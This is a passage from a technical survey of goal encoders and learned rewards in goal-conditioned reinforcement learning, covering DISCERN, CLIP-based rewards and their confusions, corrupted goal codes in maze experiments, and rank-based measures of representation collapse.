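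This is InfoNCE with K + 1 candidates. Warde-Farley and colleagues used four decoys and set β, which sharpens the choice, to 5. The encoder is a single layer on top of the policy's image features. Its loss can't change those features, so the reward can't reflect any detail of the scene that they omit.

Warde-Farley and colleagues did not use the learned reward to measure success. For two Atari games, they wrote a detector that located the player's character and checked that it was within 10% of the playable area of its position in the goal image. For simulated physics tasks, they compared the true physical states. DISCERN reached a large fraction of the goals in both games, while agents rewarded for similarity of pixels or of autoencoder features did not reliably reach goals in either. It usually matched only part of the goal image:

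| Environment | What the agent matched | What it did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, an Atari game | Position of the submarine | Positions of the fish |
| Cart with a hinged pole | Position of the cart | Angle of the pole |
| Finger beside a spinning object | Pose of the finger | Angle of the object |
| Three-dimensional maze | Position of walls and horizon in the view | The agent's own position and viewpoint |

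Ignoring the fish is sensible because the player can't control them. The agent can control the pole, though, and swinging it up takes different actions from letting it hang. These results come from the agent's behaviour rather than the encoder's vectors, and an upright pole is hard to balance, so the policy may be partly responsible. However, the agent with the autoencoder reward matched both the cart and the pole when the pole pointed down, so DISCERN's failure with hanging poles is hard to explain by the physics alone.

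### Why few decoys leave similar goals together

Four random decoys rarely include one that resembles the goal. Suppose the cart has 20 equally common positions and the encoder records only the position. At least one of the four decoys shares the goal's cart position in 19% of attempts, so the lowest possible average loss for an encoder that ignores the pole is only 0.13. With 255 random negatives, as in standard contrastive RL, about 13 share the cart position and the lowest possible average loss is 2.6. For two particular goals A and B, the chance that B appears among the decoys for A is only about 0.4%.

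Easy decoys also stop contributing much to training. Once their vectors are at right angles to the final state's vector, a perfect match already gets a probability of 97%, so training does little more to separate finer details.

The choice of true partner can make confusion between goals worse. In contrastive RL, the true partner of a state-action pair is a state that the agent reached. In DISCERN, it is the goal that the agent was pursuing, wherever the agent ended up. If the agent sets out for A and arrives at B, the loss treats A as the correct match for B and pulls their vectors together. The next time the agent pursues A and arrives at B, it earns more reward, which strengthens the behaviour that led there. The loss pushes the two vectors apart directly only in the rare attempts where one goal serves as a decoy for the other.

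DISCERN has a partial safeguard. In a quarter of its updates, it relabels the goal, replacing it with one of the last three images from the attempt, and sets the reward to 1. This ties the vectors to what the agent saw. Without relabelled goals, the agent reached only 11.4% of goals in Seaquest and 8% in Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game. An agent trained only on relabelled goals, with no learned reward, reached 12% and 11.4% respectively, about as many as a random policy. Warde-Farley and colleagues call both results preliminary. The agent trained without relabelled goals could also have done worse because its policy had fewer easy successes to learn from.

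### Text goals scored by CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made it possible to use similarity as a reward without training an encoder for the task. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained contrastively to match pictures from the web with their captions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the cosine similarity between an instruction l and the current camera image o as the reward:

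r = CLIP_text(l) · CLIP_image(o) / (|CLIP_text(l)| |CLIP_image(o)|)

"Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning" used a frozen CLIP model to train a simulated humanoid from single sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One of the researchers then watched 100 attempts per task and counted an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the time. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits. It was 64% for putting hands on hips and 0% for crossing the arms and for standing on one leg.

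This humanoid may be unable to stand on one leg because its feet are round. For the other two failures, Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish the pose from ordinary standing. They had chosen the version of each agent with the highest CLIP reward, and for crossed arms that version never succeeded. The reward alone would not have revealed this failure, which a human rater identified. They don't report which pose the humanoid adopted instead, so the result doesn't show that it reliably stood with its arms at its sides.

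Success depended heavily on CLIP's size. The humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest of four models, succeeding 100% of the time compared with 0% for the others, although agreement with human labels improved steadily with size. Giving the simulator more natural textures also raised the success rate for kneeling from 36% to 91%.

Rocamonde and colleagues also tried to remove irrelevant features by comparing the goal sentence with a neutral one, "a humanoid robot". They shifted each image vector towards the line through the two text vectors, which brought the reward closer to human labels, especially for small models. The shift can reduce the influence of the background, but it can't restore a difference in pose that the image encoder has lost.

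*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) used off-the-shelf CLIP to train one agent on thousands of language goals. Even 1,000 goals form about half a million pairs that the reward may need to distinguish.

### Look-alike images and shuffled sentences

CLIP can give nearly the same vector to images that look clearly different to a person. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong and colleagues, 2024) searched two large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. The paired images typically differed in the direction a dog faced, the number of objects or the camera position.

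Such pairs are a direct risk when the goal is an image. By the same calculation as in Four Rooms, with γ = 0.99, a look-alike with a similarity of 0.95 is worth more than the goal if it is at least six steps closer. The risk is less certain with a text goal, because two images with a similarity of 0.95 can differ by up to 0.32 in their similarity to a sentence if the difference between their vectors is parallel to the sentence's vector.

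Tong and colleagues therefore also tested CLIP-style models with captions. Their benchmark, MMVP-VLM, has nine types of visual difference with 15 image pairs each, and a model must match both images of a pair to the right descriptions. Guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's standard large CLIP model scored 19.3%, and the best of the ten models scored 39.3%. Larger models and more training data improved scores only for colour and for the state of objects, such as open or closed. The search had selected images that the OpenAI model confuses, so that model would confuse ordinary images less often than its score suggests.

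The text encoder has a similar weakness. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could choose the right caption for an image from pairs such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP chose correctly 56% of the time for spatial relations and 61% for verbs, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 62% when the wrong caption swapped the properties of two objects, as in "the open cat and the crouched door" for "the crouched cat and the open door". But BLIP, another vision-language model, scored 88% on that test.

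Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute this to contrastive training, which doesn't require models to learn word order. When they shuffled the words of every caption in two standard datasets, most models could still match images to captions almost as well. Random negatives usually mention different things, so the words alone identify the true partner, much as the walls did in Sokoban. They therefore added reordered captions and very similar images as hard negatives, which significantly improved the models' handling of relations and properties.

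A robot rewarded by such an encoder might receive almost as much reward for putting the blue block on the red one as for putting the red block on the blue one. The benchmark scores suggest this risk, but the benchmarks don't involve an agent, so they don't show that a robot would learn to stack the blocks in the wrong order.

### False-positive rewards

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, examined what happens when agents learn from such scores. They fine-tuned CLIP and X-CLIP, a version for video, on expert play in three games, then used similarity to the current instruction as an extra reward. They first tested the models on pairs in which the recording did not fulfil the instruction. They made these pairs by reversing a recording, putting "do not" in front of the instruction, swapping the order of two subtasks or cutting one of them out. The models still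 gave the pairs high scores.

The agents then collected rewards in the wrong places. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the first task is to fetch a key and leave the room, agents earned reward even for falling off cliffs. The table gives their scores in the three games, where higher is better. "Novelty" is a bonus for seeing new things, and "corrected" refers to a method described below:

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
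|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity of the current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity of recent changes | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Current frame, corrected | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Current frame, corrected, plus novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The agent did worse with either uncorrected similarity reward than with no extra reward. False positives were only part of the cause. In Minigrid, whose simple shapes look nothing like CLIP's training images, the reward also often failed to register real successes.

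Huang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by building an artificial reward that was correct except for the errors they added. In one version they removed some of the correct rewards, and in the other they gave a small one-off reward of 0.1 in some wrong places. The false rewards did more damage because they drew the agent to useless places, while missing rewards left it to keep exploring.

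Their correction pays at most once per instruction, and only if the similarity exceeds a threshold set from known successes. It also subtracts p, the share of recent steps on which that instruction's similarity passed the threshold:

r = max(1 − p, 0) if the similarity passes the threshold, and 0 otherwise

An instruction that seems fulfilled 60% of the time yields a reward of only 0.4. This correction works well against rewards that appear everywhere, but a look-alike that the agent rarely visits would still yield almost 1. If the look-alike has the same vector as the goal, any threshold that excludes it also excludes the goal. The results were also uneven, and in Crafter the corrected reward combined with novelty scored far below novelty alone.

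### Newer encoders and newer rewards

Work in 2025 and 2026 reduced CLIP's confusions but did not eliminate them. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) retrained a large CLIP model on image-editing data and long captions, raising its MMVP-VLM score from 18.5% to 30.4%. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) aligned three CLIP models with DINOv2 and gained 2.2 to 3.0 points. Other papers, including *un²CLIP* (2025) and *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026), used an image generator to improve the encoder. The 2026 paper reported gains for six CLIP models.

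As *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) points out, the benchmark behind these scores has only 135 pairs, so one pair changes the score for a type of difference by 6.67 points. The gain from 18.5% to 30.4% amounts to 16 pairs, and the gains from aligning with DINOv2 amount to three or four. SigLIP, a strong contrastive encoder, scored 39.3% in the 2026 comparison even without retraining for such details. None of these scores apply to multimodal models that process an image and an instruction together rather than comparing two finished vectors.

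Some newer robot systems don't define success by similarity. *PRTS* describes two from 2025. π*0.6 learns a value function from labels for whether each attempt succeeded, and VLAC learns from pairs of moments labelled to show which is further along in the task. Both can still misjudge a scene, but their training includes information about success that doesn't come from the encoder.

### Does PRTS tell similar instructions apart?

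PRTS uses a contrastive goal encoder but doesn't reward the robot with it. Its vector ψ(l) depends only on the instruction l, and φ(s, a) depends on the camera images, the robot's joint positions and a short sequence of actions. During pretraining, the model learns both to match the two against about 2,000 negatives and to imitate recorded actions. The developers then drop the contrastive loss, attach a new network that produces movements and train the whole model by imitation. That network uses the model's internal features, which include the full instruction, so two instructions with the same ψ(l) could still lead to different actions.

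To check the contrastive score, *PRTS* applied it to one recording of a robot putting two shoes in a box. With the correct instruction, the score rose from 0.28 at the start to 0.57 near the end. With an instruction that named soy sauce and a paper cup, it stayed between 0.04 and 0.20. Neither object was in the scene, so recognizing the shoes would be enough to tell the instructions apart. A harder test would keep the same words but swap their roles, as in "put the cup on the plate" and "put the plate on the cup".

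The robot's behaviour gives some further evidence. *PRTS* trained a second version without the contrastive loss and compared the two on LIBERO-Pro, a set of simulated tasks that differ from those in training. When the instruction was paraphrased, both versions succeeded about 97% of the time. When the scene stayed the same but the instruction asked for a different object, success was 31.5% with the contrastive loss and 20.1% without it. This gain was uneven across task groups. Success rose from 34.4% to 62.2% on tasks about spatial arrangements but fell from 10.0% to 8.8% on tasks about different objects.

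In a test on a real robot, models that had learned to place a block on a tray were given a new instruction asking for a soy-sauce bottle, while the block was still on the table. PRTS succeeded in 55% of trials, compared with 15% for π0.5 and 5% for π0, two earlier robot models. π0 mostly went on grasping the block, while π0.5 often chose the bottle but dropped it. Both count as failures, but only π0's suggests that the model was following the wrong instruction. PRTS's advantage may not come from its contrastive loss, since the models differ in many other ways.

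### Frozen, jointly trained and independent judges

As with the planted patch in Four Rooms, repeated visits never correct a frozen encoder such as CLIP. But a fixed reward is easier to inspect, because engineers can score a set of look-alike scenes before training and know that the scores won't change.

An encoder that trains alongside the policy can learn to distinguish goals it had confused, although the way DISCERN chooses positive pairs can reinforce the confusion instead. Because the encoder keeps changing, inspecting it at the start of training also gives little information about the reward at the end.

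An independent check can catch errors in both cases if it doesn't share them. A second CLIP model would be a poor choice because seven of the nine types of difference in MMVP-VLM remained difficult for all the large CLIP-style models that Tong and colleagues tested. Two multimodal language models built on CLIP image encoders tended to fail on the same types as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. People answered 95.7% of the questions about these images correctly.

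DISCERN's position detector and the human rater in the humanoid experiments were both independent in this sense, but the detector checked only the character's position, and the rater could pass a pose that lasted half the attempt. Rocamonde and colleagues recommend independent monitoring whenever an agent learns from automated rewards.

Random spot checks can miss rare confusions. If one goal in 20 has a harmful look-alike, a random sample of 20 goals will include none of these goals 36% of the time, and the sample must grow to 59 goals to bring that chance below 5%. When a check does find a false success, engineers can withhold the reward, whatever the encoder's score. If the encoder is still training, they can also add the scene as a hard negative for that goal, which directly trains the encoder to separate the two.

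## Mazes with deliberately corrupted goal codes

The cube results suggest that a better goal code can make a much better agent. The strongest evidence that the quality of a goal code may matter little comes from an experiment in simulated mazes. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) gave agents an exact goal code and then damaged it step by step, and success hardly changed. (This study is separate from their work on robot-arm planners.) However, the experiment tested only a particular kind of damage.

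### Exact distances as a goal code

The ideal code in *Dual Goal Representations* lists a goal's distance from every state. In a maze where actions have predictable results, a computer can work out much of that list. Sakib and colleagues divided each maze into small cells, 736 of them in the large ant maze, and picked landmarks at random from the recorded data. They then counted the steps on the shortest path from each landmark to every cell. The code for a goal g is

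c(g) = [d(a₁, g), d(a₂, g), …, d(a_K, g)]

where a₁ to a_K are the landmarks. K is 64 when the agent is a simple point and 256 when it is a four-legged robot (the "ant") or a humanoid.

Two learning algorithms received this code, with everything else unchanged. One was GCIVL, which learns how far each state is from each goal and then imitates the recorded actions that bring the agent closer. The other was contrastive RL, whose trained goal encoder ψ took c(g) as input instead of the raw goal. The policy in both algorithms also received the code rather than the raw goal, so it had no other information about the target.

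The comparison was with the code that Park and colleagues learn from data to approximate the same distances. The table gives success rates in percent, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference:

| Maze | Algorithm | Learned code | Exact code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium | GCIVL | 70.9 | 62.7 | −8.2 (−15.6 to −0.7) |
| Point, large | GCIVL | 46.4 | 46.3 | −0.1 (−10.7 to 10.5) |
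| Ant, medium | GCIVL | 76.5 | 68.4 | −8.0 (−17.2 to 1.1) |
| Ant, large | GCIVL | 32.2 | 30.0 | −2.2 (−11.3 to 6.9) |
| Humanoid, medium | GCIVL | 27.8 | 34.2 | 6.4 (1.5 to 11.4) |
| Point, medium | Contrastive RL | 37.8 | 57.4 | 19.5 (5.4 to 33.7) |
| Point, large | Contrastive RL | 35.4 | 43.0 | 7.6 (−18.8 to 34.1) |
| Ant, medium | Contrastive RL | 94.6 | 92.5 | −2.1 (−13.8 to 9.7) |
| Ant, large | Contrastive RL | 82.2 | 80.8 | −1.4 (−5.1 to 2.2) |

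Six of the nine differences are indistinguishable from zero, two favour the exact code and one favours the learned code. But some of the six are weak evidence that the two codes perform equally well. For example, the interval for contrastive RL in the large point maze includes both a loss of 18 points and a gain of 34.

### Adding noise to the distances

A learned code might do as well as the exact one because it is already good enough. To test this, Sakib and colleagues added random errors to the exact distances, with a standard deviation σ of 1, 2, 4 or 8, and set any negative result to zero. One kind of noise changed every distance, while far-field noise changed only the largest quarter. They drew the errors once, before training, so each goal kept the same faulty code throughout.

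They measured the damage with min-plus decoding, which estimates the distance from a state s to a goal g as

d̂(s, g) = minᵢ [ d(aᵢ, s) + cᵢ(g) ]

Each sum is the length of a route through one landmark. If the entries are exact, no sum can be less than the true distance, and the sum for a landmark on the shortest path equals that distance. The rank correlation between decoded and true distances measures quality.

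Under the strongest far-field noise, this correlation stayed at 0.997 for nearby goals but fell from 1.00 to −0.41 for the most distant ones, so the decoded distances tended to rank distant goals in reverse. In the large ant maze, success fell by only 6.4 points with GCIVL and 5.1 with contrastive RL. All 16 combinations of noise and algorithm in that maze stayed within 7.6 points of the uncorrupted code. Every confidence interval included zero, and success did not consistently fall as noise increased.

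Sakib and colleagues then replaced each cell's distances with a vector of random numbers. GCIVL succeeded 31.9% of the time with these codes, compared with 30.0% with exact distances. They conclude that the agents use the code for little more than identifying the goal.

Far-field noise had a small effect, possibly because the policies already made little use of distant goals. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) found that training on more distant goals makes a policy's actions less sensitive to the goal it receives. The maze policies trained on goals from anywhere later in the same trajectory, and many of these were presumably far away. Distant goals also often require the same next step, such as leaving the room by its only exit.

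Contrary to the general pattern, far-field noise in the large point maze cut contrastive RL's success rate from 43.0% to between 14.7% and 31.5%. Sakib and colleagues draw no strong conclusion from this because they had only two runs per noise level and the uncorrupted runs varied widely. That seems fair, but the test is worth repeating because the evidence is limited and contrastive RL in a point maze also had the largest gain from exact distances.

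The other exception came from changing how the network processes the goal code. The standard networks join the state and the goal code into one input. Sakib and colleagues instead used cross-attention, which weights landmarks according to the current state. In the large ant maze, this raised GCIVL's success from 30.0% to 63.2% with exact distances but only from 32.2% to 36.1% with the learned code. So the choice of code can matter a great deal to a network that can exploit it. However, the network did not seem to be computing shortest paths, since its attention went mostly to landmarks near the goal. Testing the random code with the same network would show whether the distances themselves caused the gain.

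### A bottleneck on the state side

The largest effects came from changing how the agent receives its own position. In the ant mazes, an observation contains 29 numbers, of which only two give the position. Sakib and colleagues appended the code for the agent's current cell to the observation, using the same kind of table as for goals. They also tried a version that needs no map, which they call position features. It computes sines and cosines of the agent's coordinates at 128 randomly chosen frequencies and adds the resulting 256 numbers to the observation. The table gives GCIVL's success in the large ant maze:

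| Input to the agent | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw goal | 15.7 |
| Learned goal code | 32.2 |
| Random goal code | 31.9 |
| Exact distances for the current state | 64.7 |
| Random code for the current state | 71.5 |
| Raw goal, with position features | 71.0 |
| Learned goal code, with position features | 83.9 |

Success was therefore about 40 points higher with a random code on the state side than on the goal side. Adding the strongest general noise to the exact state code raised success by a further 19.8 points. Contrastive RL gained less from an exact state code, rising from 80.8% to 89.9%, but it had less room to improve.

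It is unclear why this works. A wider policy network made no difference, and rescaling the two coordinates to match the other inputs cut success to 7.1%. The results with random codes suggest that the network benefits when neighbouring positions look clearly different. Yet the position features worked best with long wavelengths of about eight cells, which keep neighbouring positions similar, and worst with short wavelengths, which separate them more sharply.

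*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) gave an earlier sign of the same bottleneck. Re-encoding an ant's coordinates with a reversible function, which adds no information, helped an agent that imitated recorded actions do much better in a large maze. The agent's errors barely changed on the training data and on held-out data, but they were smaller in the states it visited during the test. Better generalization to unfamiliar states could also explain part of the new result.

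The representation of the current state may also have contributed to the light-switching result in *Dual Goal Representations*, because the exact distances there described the current state as well as the goal. That experiment compared exact distances with the raw board, although Sakib and colleagues cite the result as an improvement over a learned code.

HIQL solves these mazes better than position features do. In *OGBench*, it reached 91% in the large ant maze by using subgoals that it generates. Position features did not help in point mazes, where coordinates already make up half of the observation.

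### Distorted codes are not merged codes

These results show that control can tolerate a code with the wrong distances, but not that it can tolerate two goals with the same code, because the noise almost certainly never produced such a pair. The absence of such pairs is an inference from how Sakib and colleagues built the codes, not a result they report.

The exact distances from two neighbouring cells in the large ant maze to any landmark differ by at most one step, so the cells' codes are at most √256 = 16 apart. General noise with σ = 8 adds a separate error to each of the 256 entries of each code, which alone would typically put the two codes √(2 × 64 × 256) ≈ 181 apart. Setting negative entries to zero reduces this distance somewhat, but the noise still makes neighbouring goals easier to tell apart. Random codes separate goals even more. Among 736 random vectors of 256 numbers, even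 the most similar pair would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. These codes have neither aliasing nor dimensional collapse.

Far-field noise leaves most entries exact, and these are enough to identify the goal. They can also be enough to recover the distances that min-plus decoding gets wrong. For example, in a corridor of cells numbered 0 to 30 with a landmark in each, an agent at 0 is 25 steps from a goal at 25. If noise lowers the entry for landmark 2 from 23 to 7, min-plus decoding returns 2 + 7 = 9, because it takes the smallest sum. But the entry for landmark 24 is still correct, and it gives the true distance of 24 + 1 = 25. A network could learn to ignore the large entries and still find this distance. The correlation of −0.41 therefore reflects only the distance information that min-plus decoding extracts, which is less than the code contains.

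Sakib and colleagues nearly made this point when they explained why they did not measure quality by training a network to predict distances. Such a network predicted distances almost perfectly whether it was given raw coordinates, a random projection or the learned code, because any code that identifies the goal also determines its distances.

Every code that gives each cell its own vector has an action gap of zero, so noise can add only modelling error. Giving the same vector to two cells that need different actions creates an action gap. The contrastive critic can't undo this merger, because ψ can map codes to any vectors only as long as identical codes get the same one.

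The exact code merges all goals in the same cell, even if the ant's legs are in different positions. This does no harm in the test because success in *OGBench* depends only on the distance between the robot and the goal location.

GCIVL succeeded about twice as often with a random code as with raw goals, which suggests that telling goals apart still matters. In a raw goal, the two coordinates sit among 27 other numbers, so the network may have trouble distinguishing neighbouring goals. The other numbers may also simply interfere with learning, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

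Random codes can work here because the mazes have few goals. Training samples about a billion goals for the policy, more than a million per cell, so the network can learn what each arbitrary vector means. This would not work for cubes on a table, where most arrangements would be new and a random code would contain no information about how to reach them. Sakib and colleagues limit their conclusion to agents that learn from fixed datasets and receive coordinates rather than images, in mazes where goals are positions, so it doesn't conflict with the cube results.

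### The missing experiment

A small change to the same set-up would test aliasing directly. Before training, the experimenters would choose two cells, A and B, and give both the same code. They would then command each goal in turn and count how often the agent arrived at A, at B or at neither. As a control, a second agent would get new, different random codes for the two cells. These codes would be equally unrelated to distance, so any difference between the agents would have to come from the shared code.

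The merged agent's policy can't depend on which of the two goals it is given. Suppose it reaches A first with probability p and B first with probability q. Since p + q can't exceed 1, the agent's success rate averaged over the two goals can't exceed 50% if success means reaching the given goal first. The control agent doesn't have this limit. Contrastive RL reaches about 81% in the large ant maze, so the difference should be easy to see there.

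Neither cell in a pair should lie on the way to the other, or even an agent with perfect codes would sometimes seem to go to the wrong one. Merging two neighbouring cells should reduce performance only slightly, while merging cells at opposite ends of the maze should reduce it a lot. The experimenters could also vary how often each cell serves as a goal in training. If the corridor calculation for cube-like goals also applies here, even a modest imbalance could send the agent to the more common goal nearly every time.

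The benchmark's usual score would miss much of this. It uses only five test goals per maze, so merging other cells with each other might not affect it. Also, an episode ends only when the agent reaches the commanded goal, so an agent that first went to B and then wandered to A would count as a success.

The substitute-goal check in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* is a precedent for counting arrivals at the wrong target. In one task, it records whether a mouse looking for cheese that is usually in a corner goes to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) had no such check. It corrupted the written reasoning that guides a robot policy so that it named the wrong object, but scored only the original goal. The paper acknowledges that its scores can't separate a robot that went after the wrong object from one that failed in some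 other way. Many of the wrong objects were not in the scene, so the robot could not have reached them, whereas in a maze both the original and substitute goal cells can always be reached.

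## Measuring collapse and testing for confused goals

The missing maze experiment would measure how often an agent arrives at the wrong goal, which requires a trained agent and many trials. Researchers usually check encoders with statistics of the output vectors, which are easier to compute. These statistics can show that an encoder has collapsed, but not which goals it confuses.

### Variance

The simplest statistic is the variance of the vectors. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) plots it for C-TeC, a method that rewards an agent for reaching states with unpredictable futures. C-TeC's contrastive encoders output 64-dimensional vectors scaled to length 1. The variance held steady for most of training in simulated robot environments, and Mohamed and colleagues conclude that the encoders did not collapse.

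A variance well above zero does rule out complete collapse. It says nothing about dimensional collapse, because vectors of length 1 have a total variance of

1 − |average vector|²

This measure equals 1, its highest possible value, whenever the vectors average to zero, whether they fill all 64 dimensions or lie on a single circle. An encoder that gives half of all goals one vector and the other half the opposite vector also reaches 1, although it distinguishes only two groups of goals.

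For vectors of length 1, the average cosine similarity between goals is about 1 minus the variance, so either can be used to measure collapse. *SADL* (2026) describes a run in which this check would have detected a problem. As a model learned four control tasks together, its average cosine similarity rose from 0.910 to 0.997 between the first and fifth passes through the data. Scaled to length 1, its vectors would have lost about 97% of their variance. The model's success rate fell from 55.67% to 24.75%.

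### Effective rank and its relatives

Effective rank measures how many directions the vectors vary in. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which are the variances along perpendicular directions. Then

pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four directions with equal shares of the variance give an effective rank of 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the result is about 1.2. Other measures in common use give different values for the same vectors:

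| Measure | Value for shares 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Total variance divided by the largest variance (NE-Sum) | 1.03 |
| Participation ratio, 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 1.06 |
| Effective rank | 1.18 |
| The same formula with singular values, which are proportional to √λᵢ | 2.23 |
| Directions needed for 99% of the variance | 3 |
| Singular values needed for 99% of their sum | 4 |

Published ranks are comparable only if the researchers used the same formula. In deep reinforcement learning, for example, *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) counts the directions that hold 99% of the variance, while *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts the largest singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of all singular values.

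Where in the network the measurement is taken also matters, and measuring each layer in turn can show where low rank begins. In each of 13 runs with severely low rank, *SADL* traced the earliest abnormal layer to the visual encoder.

### RankMe and what came after it

In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed the singular-value version as a way to compare image encoders without labels. They trained 110 models with five methods. Choosing training settings by RankMe rather than by labelled performance lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a point on average.

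Their argument starts from linear classifiers. The rank of a classifier's output table is at most one higher than that of its input vectors, so low-rank vectors limit what it can represent. An inner-product critic is similarly limited, because the rank of its score table can't exceed that of its goal vectors. But the ring of goals showed that choosing the right actions can take far fewer dimensions than reproducing the right scores.

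Garrido and colleagues warned that high rank is necessary for good performance but not sufficient, and that RankMe should be used only to compare runs of the same method. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme example of a matrix of random numbers, which has full rank.

Later tests found more problems with RankMe. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) evaluated 260 vision models on six datasets. Across all models, RankMe's rank correlation with accuracy was only 0.09 to 0.46. The correlation was much higher among models of the same architecture. Among the 32 self-supervised models, it was statistically significant on only two datasets.

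Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, found that rank can rise as a model gets worse. A language model trained repeatedly on the same eight examples had a 75% higher loss on held-out text than a healthy model, yet its effective rank was 329, compared with 175 for the healthy one. Too high a learning rate also damaged the model, but in that case the singular-value measure fell when Wang first subtracted the average vector and changed inconsistently without that step.

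A few very large values can also distort the result. In a middle layer of an undamaged model with 1,024 dimensions, one direction held 99.5% of the variance. The effective rank was 1.06, while RankMe was 120. Scaling every vector to the same length raised the effective rank to 309. Goal encoders that don't fix the length of their vectors may need the same scaling before anyone reads a low rank as collapse.

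The closest parallel to confused goals is in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026). Kakati trained small LeJEPA encoders on synthetic images generated from three known factors and measured how well a linear readout could recover the factors at each stage of training. In nine of ten runs, recovery rose and then dropped abruptly, while the training loss kept falling and RankMe rose. The encoders had lost one combination of the factors but kept the others readable, so two images that differ only in that combination would be hard to tell apart from their encodings.

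On eight of eleven statistics that need no labels, the declining runs scored better than runs that did not decline. The encoder with the highest RankMe always came from after the drop had begun. A variant of another statistic, LiDAR, flagged most of the declines, but computing it required knowledge of the factors, and it moved in the direction that normally means improvement. These encoders were not contrastive, and a SimCLR model learned nothing on the same images, so it is unknown whether contrastive encoders decline this way.

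Among the newer alternatives, Arputharaj and colleagues found intrinsic dimension the most reliable. It uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each of N vectors to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours:

intrinsic dimension = N / Σ log(r₂ / r₁)

The intrinsic dimension is about 1 for points along a curve and about 2 for points on a surface, however many directions the curve or surface bends through. For the self-supervised models, lower values went with higher accuracy on five of the six datasets, with correlations of −0.46 to −0.88. This preference for lower values does not carry over to goals, because image classification rewards merging all pictures of a dog. It would be more sensible to compare the intrinsic dimension with the number of ways the goals can vary. The toy encoder that outputs (x, x²) and ignores y has an effective rank of up to 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1. Since the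 goals fill a two-dimensional floor, an intrinsic dimension of 1 is a sign of lost information.

### Rank neither implies nor excludes confusion

Suppose goals are positions along a line and ψ(g) = (1, g). After subtracting the average, the vectors vary in one direction only, so their effective rank is 1. Every goal still has its own vector. If an action leads to position s′ and the critic uses φ = (−s′², 2s′), its score is

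−s′² + 2s′g

which is highest at s′ = g. An agent at 3 with the goal 5 gives scores of 24 for stepping to 4, 21 for staying and 16 for stepping to 2. It walks to 5 and stops there, with the lowest effective rank that any set of distinct vectors can have.

At the other extreme, an encoder that outputs (|x|, y) on a floor centred on zero can have the full effective rank of 2, and its intrinsic dimension is also 2. But it gives each pair of mirror-image goals, such as (3, 5) and (−3, 5), the same vector. Merging a single pair is even harder to notice, because the spectrum would barely change if two of the 736 random codes in the ant maze became identical.

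### Lower rank with better planning

In Sub-JEPA, a world model trained without contrastive learning, lower rank accompanied better performance. Zhao, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-JEPA*, started from LeWorldModel, which learns to predict the vector of the next camera image and uses SIGReg to make its 192-number vectors spread equally in all directions. Sub-JEPA applies the same penalty separately to 16 or 32 random low-dimensional projections of each vector, which constrains the whole vector less tightly. The table gives planning success in percent, averaged over six runs:

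| Environment | LeWorldModel | Sub-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 84.3 | 95.0 |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 82.7 | 84.0 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 84.7 | 89.0 |
| Moving a cube | 67.3 | 76.3 |

Effective rank was lower with Sub-JEPA in all four environments and fell most in the two with the largest gains. Zhao and colleagues explain that these tasks vary in only a few ways, so a penalty that pushes the vectors to spread evenly over 192 dimensions fills them with variation irrelevant to the task.

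The explanation is plausible and fits the robot-image result in which 16-number encoders beat larger ones. But the comparison doesn't establish that the lower rank caused the gains, because it covers only four environments and the same change to the penalty altered both rank and success. Loosening the penalty further also reduced success on the T-shaped block, from 89% with 16 projections to 28% with 32.

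Studies of ordinary deep reinforcement learning are no more consistent. Most measure feature rank, the rank of the activations near the end of the network. *Mind the Phase* (2026) distinguishes this from the rank of the weight matrices and notes that features can collapse even when the weights have high rank. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) found that rank correlated with performance over a narrow range of training settings but not over a broad one. Some agents with collapsed features reached top performance, and others performed poorly despite high rank.

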